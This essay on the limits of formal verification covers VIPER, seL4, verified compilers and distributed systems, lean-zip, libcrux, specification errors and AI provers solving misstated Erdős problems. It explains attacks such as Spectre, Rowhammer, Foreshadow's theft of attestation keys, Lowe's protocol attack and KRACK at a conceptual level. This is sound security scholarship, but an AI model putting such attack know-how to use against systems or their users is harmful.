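John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, distinguished two kinds of specification in his notes on the dispute, *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989). For a program that controls airport landings, an "illocutionary" specification concerns what the program tells the pilots, such as clearing an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway. A "perlocutionary" specification requires that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on the sensors, the radio and whether the pilots obey. Zave and Jackson later drew a similar distinction between what a program must do and what people want to be true in the world. McCarthy held that the illocutionary specification is a purely mathematical matter, while the perlocutionary one becomes mathematical only within a theory of how pilots and aircraft behave.

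McCarthy, too, regarded verification as applied mathematics and rejected Fetzer's strong conclusion. But the distinction doesn't fully separate mathematics from physics. Whether the program's text calls for the right message is a mathematical question, but the computer in the tower depends on its circuits to send that message, so Fetzer's argument applies even before a pilot hears it.

Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, tried to refute even the modest conclusion. In *Fetzer*, an email to other specialists, Ladkin (2019) explains that verification compares a program with a specification, and that Fetzer left specifications out. Calling a program "correct" is therefore incomplete without saying what it is supposed to do. If a specification is logically equivalent to "true", it permits any behaviour, so every running program meets it, and the proof takes one step. At least one proof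 therefore gives certainty about a physical machine.

The refutation works, but only because the specification rules nothing out, so even a computer that is on fire satisfies it. Once a specification excludes something a machine could physically do, a proof that the machine will meet it needs a premise about physics. In the 1990s Ladkin also offered a less trivial case, a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. If the program had been proved correct down to the logic gates and still gave a wrong answer, the fault would have to lie in the physical chip. Such a proof helps locate the fault, but it can't show in advance that the chip will work.

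### What was proved about VIPER

The microprocessor in the advertisements was VIPER, a 32-bit chip that Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE) had designed for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power stations. It was deliberately simple and stopped whenever it detected an error. Its designers described it at four levels of detail. The top level specified what each instruction does. The major-state model divided each instruction into phases, the block model showed the main components and how data flowed between them, and the lowest level showed the individual logic gates. A full proof would have connected all four levels.

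Promotional material spoke of "a proof that the chip conforms to" its formal specification. Avra Cohn of Cambridge University, who did the machine-checked proofs under contract, contradicted this in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989). NASA then commissioned a review from an American company, Computational Logic, and Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, reached much the same verdict. Their report and Cohn's account give this picture:

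| Link | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Top-level specification to major-state model | Complete machine-checked proof |
| Top-level specification to block model | Machine-checked derivation of what the block model does for each instruction, without a proof that this matches the specification |
| Block model to logic gates | Simulation with over 6,000 test patterns, without a proof that they cover every case |
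| Logic gates to silicon | Tests of actual chips |

The one complete proof took six months and more than a million inference steps, but it established little. Both models in the proof represented the arithmetic unit with the same unexamined expression, so the proof would have succeeded no matter what that unit did. The top-level specification also left out two of the chip's main safety features, resetting it and stopping it when memory failed to respond, so no proof against that specification could have shown that they worked.

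Some of the errors found were in the models. In one model, the chip checked whether the instruction it had just finished was illegal, instead of checking the one it had just fetched. An earlier hand proof had missed this error. The real chips did not have the fault, because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. Cohn also swapped the names of two lines when translating a diagram into logic, derived plausible results from the faulty version, and noticed only by chance. A chip can likewise have a fault that its model lacks.

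Fetzer's gap is only the last row of the table. The two rows above it concern relations between formal descriptions, which more work could settle. Wong (1993), in *Formal verification of VIPER's ALU*, later proved that an arithmetic unit built from 4-bit slices gives the same results as its 32-bit specification, which the simulations had not established. However, no such proof could cover the physical chip. Cohn wrote that neither a physical chip nor an intention is something "to which the word 'proof' meaningfully applies". In a foreword to Brock and Hunt's report, John Kershaw, the leader of the VIPER project, conceded the point and credited Fetzer with it. RSRE had put almost as much effort into guarding against breakdowns as into the correctness of the design, for instance by running two processors side by side and stopping both if they disagreed. Kershaw added that a design fault shared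 by the two processors may still defeat both.

Calling VIPER "proved" led to legal disputes. According to a Computer Weekly story that Phil Windley forwarded in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* (1990), Teknis, an Australian company building a railway-crossing system around VIPER, threatened to sue over misrepresentation. In Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament, a defence minister replied that theoreticians disagreed about how far VIPER was "proved" and that nobody had found an error in its design. He declined to say more because of legal proceedings. Charter Technologies, which sold the technology under licence, had sued the ministry but went into liquidation before a court could rule. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *The fangs of the VIPER* (1991), saw in the affair a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. As far as anyone knows, the chip was good, but its promoters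 had used "proof" to describe a finished proof, an unfinished proof, a set of simulations and some tests.

### seL4 and its list of assumptions

Verification has advanced considerably since VIPER, and seL4 is probably the best example. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and decides which parts of memory every other program may use. In 2009 Gerwin Klein, Gernot Heiser and others in Sydney completed a machine-checked proof about its roughly 8,700 lines of C code.

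The theorem states that the code refines an abstract specification of the kernel, which means the specification allows everything the C code can do according to a formal model of the C language. Any property that holds for every behaviour in the specification therefore holds for the code. Among other things, the code never reads past the end of a buffer or gets stuck in an endless loop. Later proofs showed that the compiled program matches the C code on some processors, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted there. Others showed that a program can't alter memory it has no permission to write to (integrity) and can't learn another program's secrets through the channels in the model (confidentiality).

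Unlike VIPER's promoters, seL4's developers publish the assumptions behind their proof. A few hundred lines of hand-written assembly code must be correct, and the start-up code must leave the kernel in a correct initial state. The kernel must manage the processor's caches correctly, and other devices must not bypass the kernel to write to memory. The hardware must work as specified, and nobody may have tampered with it. For confidentiality, the model must also include every channel through which information can flow. The developers acknowledge that this last assumption is false, because the model leaves out how long operations take.

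In January 2018 researchers announced Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit that omission. Fast processors predict what a program will do next and start on it early. For example, a program may check that a position lies inside a list before reading from it. While the check is running, the processor may predict that it will succeed and start the read. If the position is actually beyond the end of the list, the read may return a secret number, say 42. The processor may then use that number to choose which of 256 memory locations to load next. When the check fails, the processor discards this work, and its registers show no trace of it. But the contents of location 42 are still in the cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker who times a read from each of the 256 locations can learn the secret, because location 42 takes a few nanoseconds to read instead of about a hundred.

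None of this contradicts seL4's theorems. Their model leaves out timing and speculative execution, so in the model an attacker sees the same thing whether the secret is 42 or 43. The kernel still meets its specification, and the confidentiality theorem still holds for the channels it covers, but the secret leaks through one it doesn't cover.

Heiser's group proposed a remedy called time protection, in which the kernel clears or divides up all the hardware state that could affect timing whenever it switches between programs. Proving this would require listing everything that can influence timing and showing that no secret affects anything on the list, but it would not require a model of exact timings. This over-approximation is sound provided the list is complete. But the group found that mainstream processors gave the kernel no way to clear all of this state, so the hardware would have to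 change first.

Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory, weakens the guarantee more. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues flipped bits in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. The following year researchers at Google used such flips to take over a Linux machine. Flipping bits in the page tables, which record what memory each program may use, gave their program write access to one of its own page tables. The same kind of flip under seL4 could give a program access that the kernel never granted. The seL4 theorems all assume that memory keeps what the processor last wrote there, so they guarantee nothing on a machine where that is false.

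A model in which any bit may flip at any moment would cover Rowhammer, but we could prove hardly anything useful in it. Error-correcting memory allows a less pessimistic assumption, such as that at most one bit flips in each 64-bit word, an error the hardware can repair. But researchers have since used Rowhammer to flip enough bits in one word to get past that repair.

Both attacks fell under assumptions that seL4's developers had already stated. The warning about timing was specific enough to act on, but "the hardware works as specified" is so broad that it would not have led anyone to suspect neighbouring rows of memory. A list of assumptions is more useful to a user when each one is narrow enough to test and someone has tested it on the hardware in question.

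### Is this the machine in the proof?

All of this assumes that the machine is the one the proof describes. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposals for provably safe technology include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Suppose a laboratory receives such a machine along with a valid proof. The proof describes a design, and it cannot show that the machine delivered has the same circuits, runs the same software and contains no hidden extras. Someone who uses an AI system over the internet is in a worse position, because they have no machine to inspect.

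Inspection can supply some of the missing evidence. A laboratory can strip a chip layer by layer, photograph it and compare the images with the design. This destroys the chip, so the laboratory can inspect only a sample, and it can draw conclusions about the rest of the batch only if it chose the sample at random. If 1% of a large batch had been altered, a random sample of 300 would miss every altered chip about 5% of the time. Sampling is therefore good at detecting widespread tampering but nearly useless against someone who alters one chip for one customer. Some changes are also very hard to see. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed that changing only the chemical doping of a few transistors can sabotage a circuit while leaving the wiring looking exactly as it should.

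Remote attestation is meant to show a user what software a distant machine has loaded. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip, and the chip uses it to sign a fingerprint of that software. A user who checks the signature learns that something holding the key reported that software. This is much better than taking the operator's word, but the user has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key. In 2018 Foreshadow, an attack related to Spectre, extracted such keys from Intel processors, which would have let an attacker sign false reports from a machine running any software.

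Tamper-evident hardware is another way to protect the key. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors that erase the key when someone interferes with the device, so that it can no longer sign reports. An inspector could then check and seal the machine once and rely on its signatures afterwards, instead of watching it continuously. The sensors must detect every practical method of tampering, and engineers can find out whether they do only by trying to defeat them. The sensors also don't protect against changes made before the key was installed, so a chip altered at the factory would sign its reports like any other.

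## What went wrong in software that had been verified

Almost every verified program depends on unverified code to read its input, send its messages and write its results to disk. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) studies what happens when developers do not make clear where the verified code ends. This verification boundary often lies between two files of the same product, where users are unlikely to notice it.

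Four investigations between 2011 and 2026 looked for faults in verified software. Some were inside the proof, in a wrong specification or a false lemma. Others were in the product's own unverified code, or in the rest of the trusted base, such as shared libraries, runtimes and proof tools. A few came from a mismatch between the program and its formal model.

### Random programs for a verified compiler

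CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its optimising stages preserve a program's meaning. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it along with ten ordinary compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, each with only one correct result under the C standard. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the outputs and compared the results. If one compiler's result differed from the others, that compiler was almost certainly wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. All 11 compilers crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

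One function that CompCert mistranslated checks whether −1 is less than or equal to an expression whose value is always 0 or 1. The comparison is true, but the compiled code evaluated it as false, apparently because it treated both values as unsigned numbers, where the bits of −1 represent 4,294,967,295. This bug and five like it were in CompCert's then-unverified front end, the stage that reads the source code.

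Two other bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, which can't go below −32,768, but the model left out this limit. CompCert therefore produced an instruction containing −44,432. The assembler, which turns instructions into binary code, rejected it, so no faulty program resulted.

CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end. Yang and colleagues tested the new version for about six CPU-years, and it was the only compiler in which they found no wrong-code errors. This is good evidence that the proof worked, because they had designed Csmith mainly to find bugs in the optimising stages, and it found such bugs in every other compiler they tested. The evidence doesn't cover floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory, since Csmith never generated programs that used them.

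### Three distributed systems

A distributed system can keep copies of its data on several servers so that it survives the loss of one. The servers follow a protocol, such as Paxos or Raft, to agree on the order of requests, and programmers often make mistakes when implementing these protocols. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, wrote tests and simulated unreliable networks and disks. They found 16 bugs. None were in the protocols, although they spent more than eight months looking specifically for protocol bugs.

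Eleven of the bugs involved the shim, the thin layer of code that connects a verified program to the network and the operating system. Nine of these could make a server crash or hang. Verdi deleted its old snapshot of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost everything in the snapshot. A client could also put a line break inside a request and make the server treat the rest as a separate command.

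Chapar's proof was about causal consistency, which means that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause. Suppose Alice stores "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request". Bob reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under another key. If the network delivers Alice's first message a second time, Chapar applies it again, so Carol can read Bob's "Reply" and then find "NA" where the request should be. Chapar's developers correctly answered that causal consistency is guaranteed if the network behaves as their model assumes, but they had built Chapar on UDP, which can duplicate or lose messages.

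One of the eleven bugs caused a crash in code generated from a verified program. When a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server had to list the missing entries. The function that did this called itself once per entry and ran out of stack memory. The function was correct in the model, where memory is unlimited.

Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's server ignored duplicate requests, as users would expect, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to stop the server from ignoring duplicates, and it still passed verification. When they combined the specification with IronFleet's example counter application, they could prove that a single request might leave the counter at any value. IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug, because the guarantee as they defined it had never covered duplicates. They added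 a comment to the code saying so. In Chapar, a check in an example program tested a condition that was always true at that point, so it could never fail.

The last three bugs were in verification tools. IronFleet's build tool read only the verifier's first message, which reported no errors, and missed a second message reporting that the prover had crashed. The prover crashed because its package combined a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries, so the build tool approved every program it received, including one that asserted "false". A faulty installation was enough to cause this failure, unlike the soundness bugs found in Lean's kernel in 2026, which required unusual definitions.

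Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems to see what the proofs had achieved. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in protocols, with at least one in each system. The proofs therefore seem to have removed a kind of bug that persists in mature software, though it made up only about 2% of the sample. Another 390 bugs were in storage and management tools, and many of their features had no counterpart in the verified prototypes. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the bug totals directly, since the unverified systems had far more features and users.

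### A compression library proved by AI

In February 2026 Lean's chief architect announced that AI could now convert production software to a verified form. According to de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, Anthropic's Claude had rewritten zlib, a compression library found in countless systems, in Lean with minimal human guidance. The new version, lean-zip, passed zlib's existing tests, and Claude then proved theorems about it. The main one states that for any data smaller than 1 GiB (1,073,741,824 bytes) and any compression level,

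decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

De Moura says the size limit was a by-product of the proof. Claude had given the algorithm a fixed number of steps, and the limit ensured that it would not run out of them. Lean's slides from June show a later version in which the caller chooses the limit.

The theorem is useful because it rules out data loss, but it leaves a lot out. It would still hold if "compress" and "decompress" both returned their input unchanged, so it doesn't show that files get smaller. It also doesn't require compatibility with zlib's file format. The evidence that lean-zip compresses data and reads real zlib files comes mainly from the tests and from other theorems about its parts. Nor does the theorem cover damaged or malicious files that lean-zip's compressor could never have produced, which are the files an attacker would send.

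In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes tested lean-zip on such files. He removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified and give up early, then told Claude to attack the code. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of mutated inputs, for about 19 hours. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks against zlib. After 105,823,818 runs, Claude had found no memory faults in the verified code, but it had found one in Lean's runtime and a crash in lean-zip's archive parser.

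The runtime fault was an integer overflow, like the one in binary search. To store n bytes, the runtime requested n + 24 bytes of memory, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping data. A 156-byte ZIP file could falsely record the size of its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. Adding 24 gives a number too large for 64 bits, so the sum wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes but allowed the program to read far more data into them. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and so potentially any Lean program that read files. Lean released a fix on 14 April, which also made similar overflows elsewhere cause a crash instead of corrupting memory.

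The archive parser failed in a simpler way. It did not check the size stated in a ZIP file, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes made it request more memory than the computer had. The standard unzip program checks the stated size first. Nobody had proved any theorems about this parser, yet kirancodes had described the stripped-down code as "purely the verified code". If someone testing the library could mistake unverified code for verified code, an ordinary user probably could too.

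The absence of memory faults in the verified code is impressive, but the proof may not be the main reason for it. The equation above covers only files that lean-zip compressed itself, and the fuzzers mostly sent it other files. Claude credited Lean's type system with eliminating the memory errors that had affected zlib for decades. Much of that protection would also apply to a Lean program without any theorems about compression. A fair test of the proof's contribution would compare lean-zip with an unverified version in an equally safe language.

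Readers on the programming forum Hacker News objected that the title was misleading, since neither bug was in anything Lean had proved. The tester replied that the whole binary was a fair target, and that someone whose bitcoins had been stolen would not care which layer was at fault. The readers were right about the theorem, which needed no correction after the fixes, but people run the whole program, so bugs outside the proof still matter to them.

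### The libcrux dispute

Cryptographic code is a natural candidate for proof because it is short, mathematical and dangerous to get wrong. The company Cryspen calls libcrux "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library" in the documentation that contains its *Security Policy*. *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), by the cryptography auditing firm Symbolic Software, says Cryspen's publicity also promised "the highest level of assurance". The paper announced the first of a series of bugs, and Symbolic Software's Nadim Kobeissi eventually reported thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, a related Cryspen library.

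Nine of the bugs were in unverified code. One made different processors compute different results, which caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal's new encryption protocol. Another reset a message counter to zero after about four billion messages. Each message needs a new number, and with some ciphers an eavesdropper who sees two messages encrypted under the same number can recover their contents.

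Bhargavan (2026), a co-founder of Cryspen, replied to the early findings in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, before Kobeissi had reported the other four. Bhargavan wrote that libcrux was a young, pre-release library, that not all of it was verified, and that its guarantees covered only the verified modules. Each module's documentation stated what had been proved. Bhargavan added that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" and invited readers to look for some.

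Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which uses "CE Labs" to mean Cryspen, reported three bugs in response. All concerned ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM compresses numbers from 0 to 3,328 into fewer bits and later expands them again. Expanding a d-bit number y means computing 3329·y / 2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. The correct way to do this is to add half of 2ᵈ before dividing, then round down. The specification instead added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 rounded down and is the right amount for the compression step. With one bit, it therefore expanded 0 to 1664/2 = 832 instead of 0.

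The second bug was a missing conversion step in the specification of encryption. The third was a lemma claiming that a function that extracts 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, returns only 0 or 1. (The fourth of the faults in Kobeissi's later count was a wrong specification of multiplication in ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures.)

In the first two cases, the Rust code that users run was correct and only the specification was wrong. An attempt to prove that the code met this specification should have failed and exposed the error, but the build system was set to accept the relevant proofs without checking them. It also accepted the false lemma unchecked, because the full check was slow and off by default. Cryspen's status page still listed these parts as verified.

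Bhargavan's claim is defensible if "verified code" means the Rust program, since these three bugs did not make it misbehave. But those parts of the program were not verified, because nobody had checked their proofs. The dispute was hostile. Symbolic Software accuses Cryspen of blocking its account and later adopting its fixes, and its posts are clearly written to make each finding look as bad as possible. But the arithmetic error in the specification is easy to confirm by hand. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides with Kobeissi, reports that only 58.4% of the deployed ML-KEM code has its proofs checked, and quotes Bhargavan as admitting that "we did not do great with these advisories". Since February 2026, Cryspen's policy has been to publish a security advisory for every release that fixes a bug.

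### From Rust to the model

Even where Cryspen does check the proofs, they are about a translation of the Rust program, not the program itself. A tool called hax translates the program into F*, a language designed for proofs. Hax does this in 35 steps, and nobody has proved that they preserve the program's meaning. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) uses five small cryptographic programs to demonstrate places where they don't. These were constructed examples, not faults in libcrux. Each program compiled, passed ordinary tests and went through hax without a warning.

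In one example, the F* model stops the program when an integer sum overflows. Rust does the same while developers are testing, but in the optimized version that users receive, the sum silently wraps around. The theorem guarantees a correct result when inputs are small enough and a crash otherwise, but users could get a wrong answer instead of the crash.

Another example is ChaCha20, a cipher that repeatedly rotates 32-bit numbers by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. The F* library did not define rotation beyond stating that rotating a 32-bit number gives another 32-bit number. A programmer could rotate by 15, 11, 7 and 6 places instead, which would produce a weak cipher, and the same proof would still be accepted.

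A programmer can also tell hax to assume a fact, which becomes an axiom in the proof but has no effect on the running program. Kobeissi wrote a function that set a bit of a secret key to 1, then assumed that the bit was 0. The contradiction made every later claim about the function provable. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) reports that F* fully accepted this program and the two described above. The other two programs, which involved loops, failed for a reason unrelated to the demonstration, though projects that use hax often accept such modules without full checking.

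The false assumption is probably the least worrying of these examples, because it appears in the source code, where an auditor can search for it. The overflow is worse because it can happen without anyone writing anything false. Symbolic Software concedes that hax gives "genuine verification" for simple code with fixed-length loops, and that its developers could fix several of the gaps fairly easily. But some gaps are built into the approach, because hax discards information about references and memory clean-up early in the translation.

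Lean avoids this step because programmers write the program and the proof in the same language, which de Moura presents as one of Lean's main advantages. A compiler must still turn the program into machine code and connect it to a runtime, and lean-zip's overflow occurred in the runtime.

### Where the faults were

The four investigations found 39 faults whose location can be identified. This count excludes a few CompCert crashes with no reported location and Kobeissi's constructed examples.

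| Software | Inside the proof | Unverified code | Trusted base | Between program and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 2 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| lean-zip | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 25 | 5 | 3 |

Strictly, the trusted base includes any unverified code that the guarantee depends on, but the table counts a product's own code separately from the tools and libraries it shares with other software. Some classifications are debatable, such as the inclusion in the trusted-base column of a Chapar fault caused by a standard library function's confusing behaviour.

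Almost two-thirds of the faults were in unverified code that shipped as part of the product. These counts are not failure rates, because the testers searched some places much harder than others. Bhargavan gives something closer to a rate for HACL*, an older verified cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux. It has about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified sources and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code, just over 1% of the total. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, while users more commonly found bugs in the connecting code.

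Fonseca and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the reliability of the verified parts. One programming mistake is enough to make an ordinary program fail, but a verified component fails only if the specification or the verifier also contains a mistake that happens to hide the first. This protection depends on someone running the proof, as libcrux shows.

The verified parts may also have been easier to get right. Developers usually start with components that have a clear purpose and a precise published description, such as the Raft protocol or the ML-KEM standard, and leave the less clearly defined parts for later. All the systems in the table are conventional programs, made of functions whose jobs someone can describe. They are also fairly small. Verdi, the largest of the three distributed systems, has 54,000 lines, compared with 374,000 for Cassandra, an unverified system in the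 same study. The results therefore support the use of proof for software of this kind, but they provide little evidence about how well it would work for a large neural network, whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers.

A product's reputation can easily go beyond what its proofs cover. The slides for de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describe lean-zip as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input", a month after de Moura published a theorem with a 1 GiB limit. Libcrux was "formally verified" on its title page while its build system skipped some of the proofs. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic code as in libcrux, but found that the two projects handled them very differently. They differed in whether they systematically documented the boundary between verified and unverified code, ran the proofs automatically after every change, and told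 users clearly which parts the proofs covered.

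## Whether the specification says what was meant

The wrong constant in libcrux's specification was easy to confirm because a published standard gives the right one. Most specifications have nothing as definite to check against, so the writer has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended purpose. If it doesn't, there is a specification error, even though the proof is valid and the system satisfies the statement.

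### Sorting a list

Suppose a programmer specifies a sorting program by requiring that its output be in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no elements out of order. The programmer could add that the output must be as long as the input, but then the program could return a row of zeros. If both lists must also contain the same values, the program could still return 1, 1, 3 when given 3, 1, 3. The programmer needs to require that every value occur exactly as often in the output as in the input, which leaves 1, 3, 3 as the only permitted answer.

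No proof could have revealed that this condition was missing, because the empty-list program satisfies "the output is in ascending order", and the proof is the same whether the programmer wanted a sorted copy or any ascending list. A person writing the proof by hand might notice that it never mentions the input and become suspicious, but an automatic prover would report success.

Specifications also tend to leave out things that nobody expects a program to change. For example, a search program is meant to find a given value in a list and return its position. If the specification doesn't forbid changing the list, the program can satisfy it by writing the value into the first position and returning 1.

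Experts make these mistakes too. In the 1970s Susan Gerhart proved that a program for generating magic squares was correct. In a magic square, every row, column and main diagonal has the same sum. She had become absorbed in the number theory the proof needed and forgot to require that an N-by-N square contain each whole number from 1 to N² once, so a square full of zeros would have passed. She also heard of a professor who set the same incomplete problem as homework and received a program that filled the square with zeros.

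The best-known early case is a program for arranging text into lines, which Peter Naur published with a proof in 1969. The program was supposed to break lines only at a blank or an existing line break, fit as much as possible on each line, and never exceed a maximum length. *On formalism in specifications* (2016) recounts that Goodenough and Gerhart later found seven errors in it. One was that it never printed the last word of a text unless a blank or a line break followed it. Naur's requirements did not specify how a text ends or what to do with two blanks in a row.

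Ralph London had already corrected one of the faults and proved several facts about the new version, including that each word it printed came out correctly. The program could still omit the last word, because London had not proved that it printed every word.

Goodenough and Gerhart then wrote a longer and very careful English specification. In 1985 Bertrand Meyer found ambiguities in that too. For example, it required correct output up to the point of an error without defining that point. Meyer recommended writing a formal specification first and using it to produce a short, clear English one. This works well against vagueness, since a writer using a formal language has to settle questions that could be left open in English. It would not have helped much with the magic square, where the written conditions were clear but one was missing.

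### Secure against which attacker?

In cryptography, the missing condition often concerns what an attacker can do. Strictly speaking, such a condition belongs to the theorem's assumptions, but the effect is the same. The theorem is true, and "secure" means less in it than users think.

Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol in 1978 that lets two people confirm each other's identity over a network. Alice sends Bob her name and a random number, say 17, encrypted so that only Bob can read them. Bob replies with 17 and a number of his own, say 42, encrypted for Alice. She returns 42, encrypted for Bob. Each has now shown they can read messages meant for the person they claim to be. In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham used a formal logic to derive that Alice and Bob could both regard the two numbers as shared secrets.

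Gavin Lowe found an attack in 1995. Suppose Alice starts a genuine conversation with Mallory, a registered but dishonest user. Mallory decrypts her 17, encrypts it again for Bob and sends it to him in Alice's name. Bob answers with 17 and 42, encrypted for Alice. Mallory can't read this, but forwards it to Alice, who recognises her own 17 and thinks it is Mallory's reply. She sends 42 back, encrypted for Mallory, who passes it on to Bob. Bob now believes he is talking to Alice. If Bob is a bank, Mallory can ask him to move Alice's money.

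The 1989 analysis allowed for hostile outsiders but explicitly left out untrustworthy participants. Lowe stated the missing requirement: if Bob finishes what appears to be a conversation with Alice, then Alice must have been having that conversation with Bob. An automatic checker could find the attack once it had this requirement and a model in which the attacker was also a user. Including Bob's name in his reply fixes the flaw, because Alice can then see that the reply did not come from Mallory.

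The security proof for Rabin's encryption contains the attack that Rivest noticed. The scheme uses a number n that is the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after division by n. To decrypt it, the receiver finds a square root, which is easy only for someone who knows the primes. The proof shows how to turn any method of finding these roots into a way of factoring n. For example, if n is 77 and the chosen number is 10, its square, 100, leaves a remainder of 23. The numbers below 77 whose squares leave this remainder are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the method returns 32, subtracting 10 gives 22, and the largest common factor of 22 and 77 is 11, one of the secret primes.

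No attacker is supposed to have such a method, but the legitimate user does. An attacker who persuades the user to decrypt 23 and learns that the answer was 32 can factor n and read everything sent to that user. The theorem still holds for the attackers it covers, who only intercept messages. MIRI cites a related case from 1998, in which Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of RSA encryption using only the error messages returned after failed attempts.

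The KRACK attack on Wi-Fi involved a different kind of omission. When a phone joins a protected network, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a key. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford proved that this exchange keeps the key secret and assures each side of the other's identity. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens announced that they could nevertheless read traffic on most Wi-Fi devices.

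The phone installs the key when it receives the third message. If its reply gets lost, the access point sends the third message again. When this happened, many phones installed the same key a second time, which reset their packet counter to its starting value. An attacker could cause this by blocking the reply. As in the libcrux counter bug, the phone then reused counter values, and so encrypted two different packets with the same stream of secret numbers. Combining the two encrypted packets cancels that stream, so anyone who can guess the contents of one packet can work out the other.

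The 2005 theorem still held after KRACK, since the key stayed secret and both sides were who they claimed to be. But the proof covered only agreement on the key, not what devices did with it afterwards, so nobody had required that a device install each key only once. Users cared about the privacy of their messages, which depends on more than key secrecy.

### Accidents and requirements

Nancy Leveson, one of the ten computer scientists who answered Fetzer in 1989, has spent about forty years examining hundreds of accidents involving software. She concludes that virtually all of them stemmed from unsafe requirements. She writes that none of them happened because software wrongly implemented requirements that were correct, complete and safe, so formal verification would not have prevented any of them.

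The loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 fits this account. According to *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017), engineers knew that its touchdown sensors gave a brief false signal when the landing legs unfolded, but the software requirements omitted this. The most likely explanation for the crash is that the program treated this signal as a landing and shut down the engines in mid-air. A program proved to meet those requirements could still have shut down the engines too early.

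The Mars Climate Orbiter, lost a few months earlier, fits less well. It flew too low because a program on the ground supplied figures in imperial units, although the written interface specification required metric ones. Checking the program against that specification would have exposed the fault, so Leveson's "none" seems too strong. Her evidence also reflects a selection effect. Engineers test safety-critical software heavily before using it, and tests are much better at finding departures from a specification than flaws in it, so the accidents that still happen will come mostly from flawed requirements. Her evidence suggests that for a well-tested system, a proof of correctness would leave most of the remaining risk in place, but it doesn't show that implementation errors are rare or harmless.

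### Proofs of the wrong theorem

AI provers have shown that specification errors happen often even in mathematics, where they should be easiest to avoid because statements are short and precise and don't mention the physical world. Many examples come from the more than a thousand problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom lists the problems on a website, and volunteers and Google DeepMind have translated many into Lean.

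In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for Erdős problem 124, which had apparently been open for nearly 30 years. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, Bloom explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the question and that Aristotle had proved the easier one. The harder version was in the original 1996 paper, and Bloom suggested that Erdős might have miswritten it a year later. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, noted that a hypothesis had been omitted, and that without it the problem follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. If a list of whole numbers starts with 1 and each later number is at most one more than the sum of those before it, then by Brown's criterion every positive whole number can be made by adding up different members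 of the list.

The Lean statement also contained a hypothesis that did not belong, according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes DeepMind's library of Lean statements. Aristotle's proof happened not to use that hypothesis.

Problem 728 asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where n! means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. The sum a + b must exceed n by more than a multiple of log n, and a and b must each be larger than a small fixed fraction of n. As published, the problem had a trivial solution, because the two products are identical when a and b both equal n. The intended problem also limits how far a + b can exceed n, which rules this out. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the intended meaning was still unclear when AI systems began working on the problem. After people clarified it, GPT-5.2 Pro found an argument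 for the new version and Aristotle turned the argument into a Lean proof.

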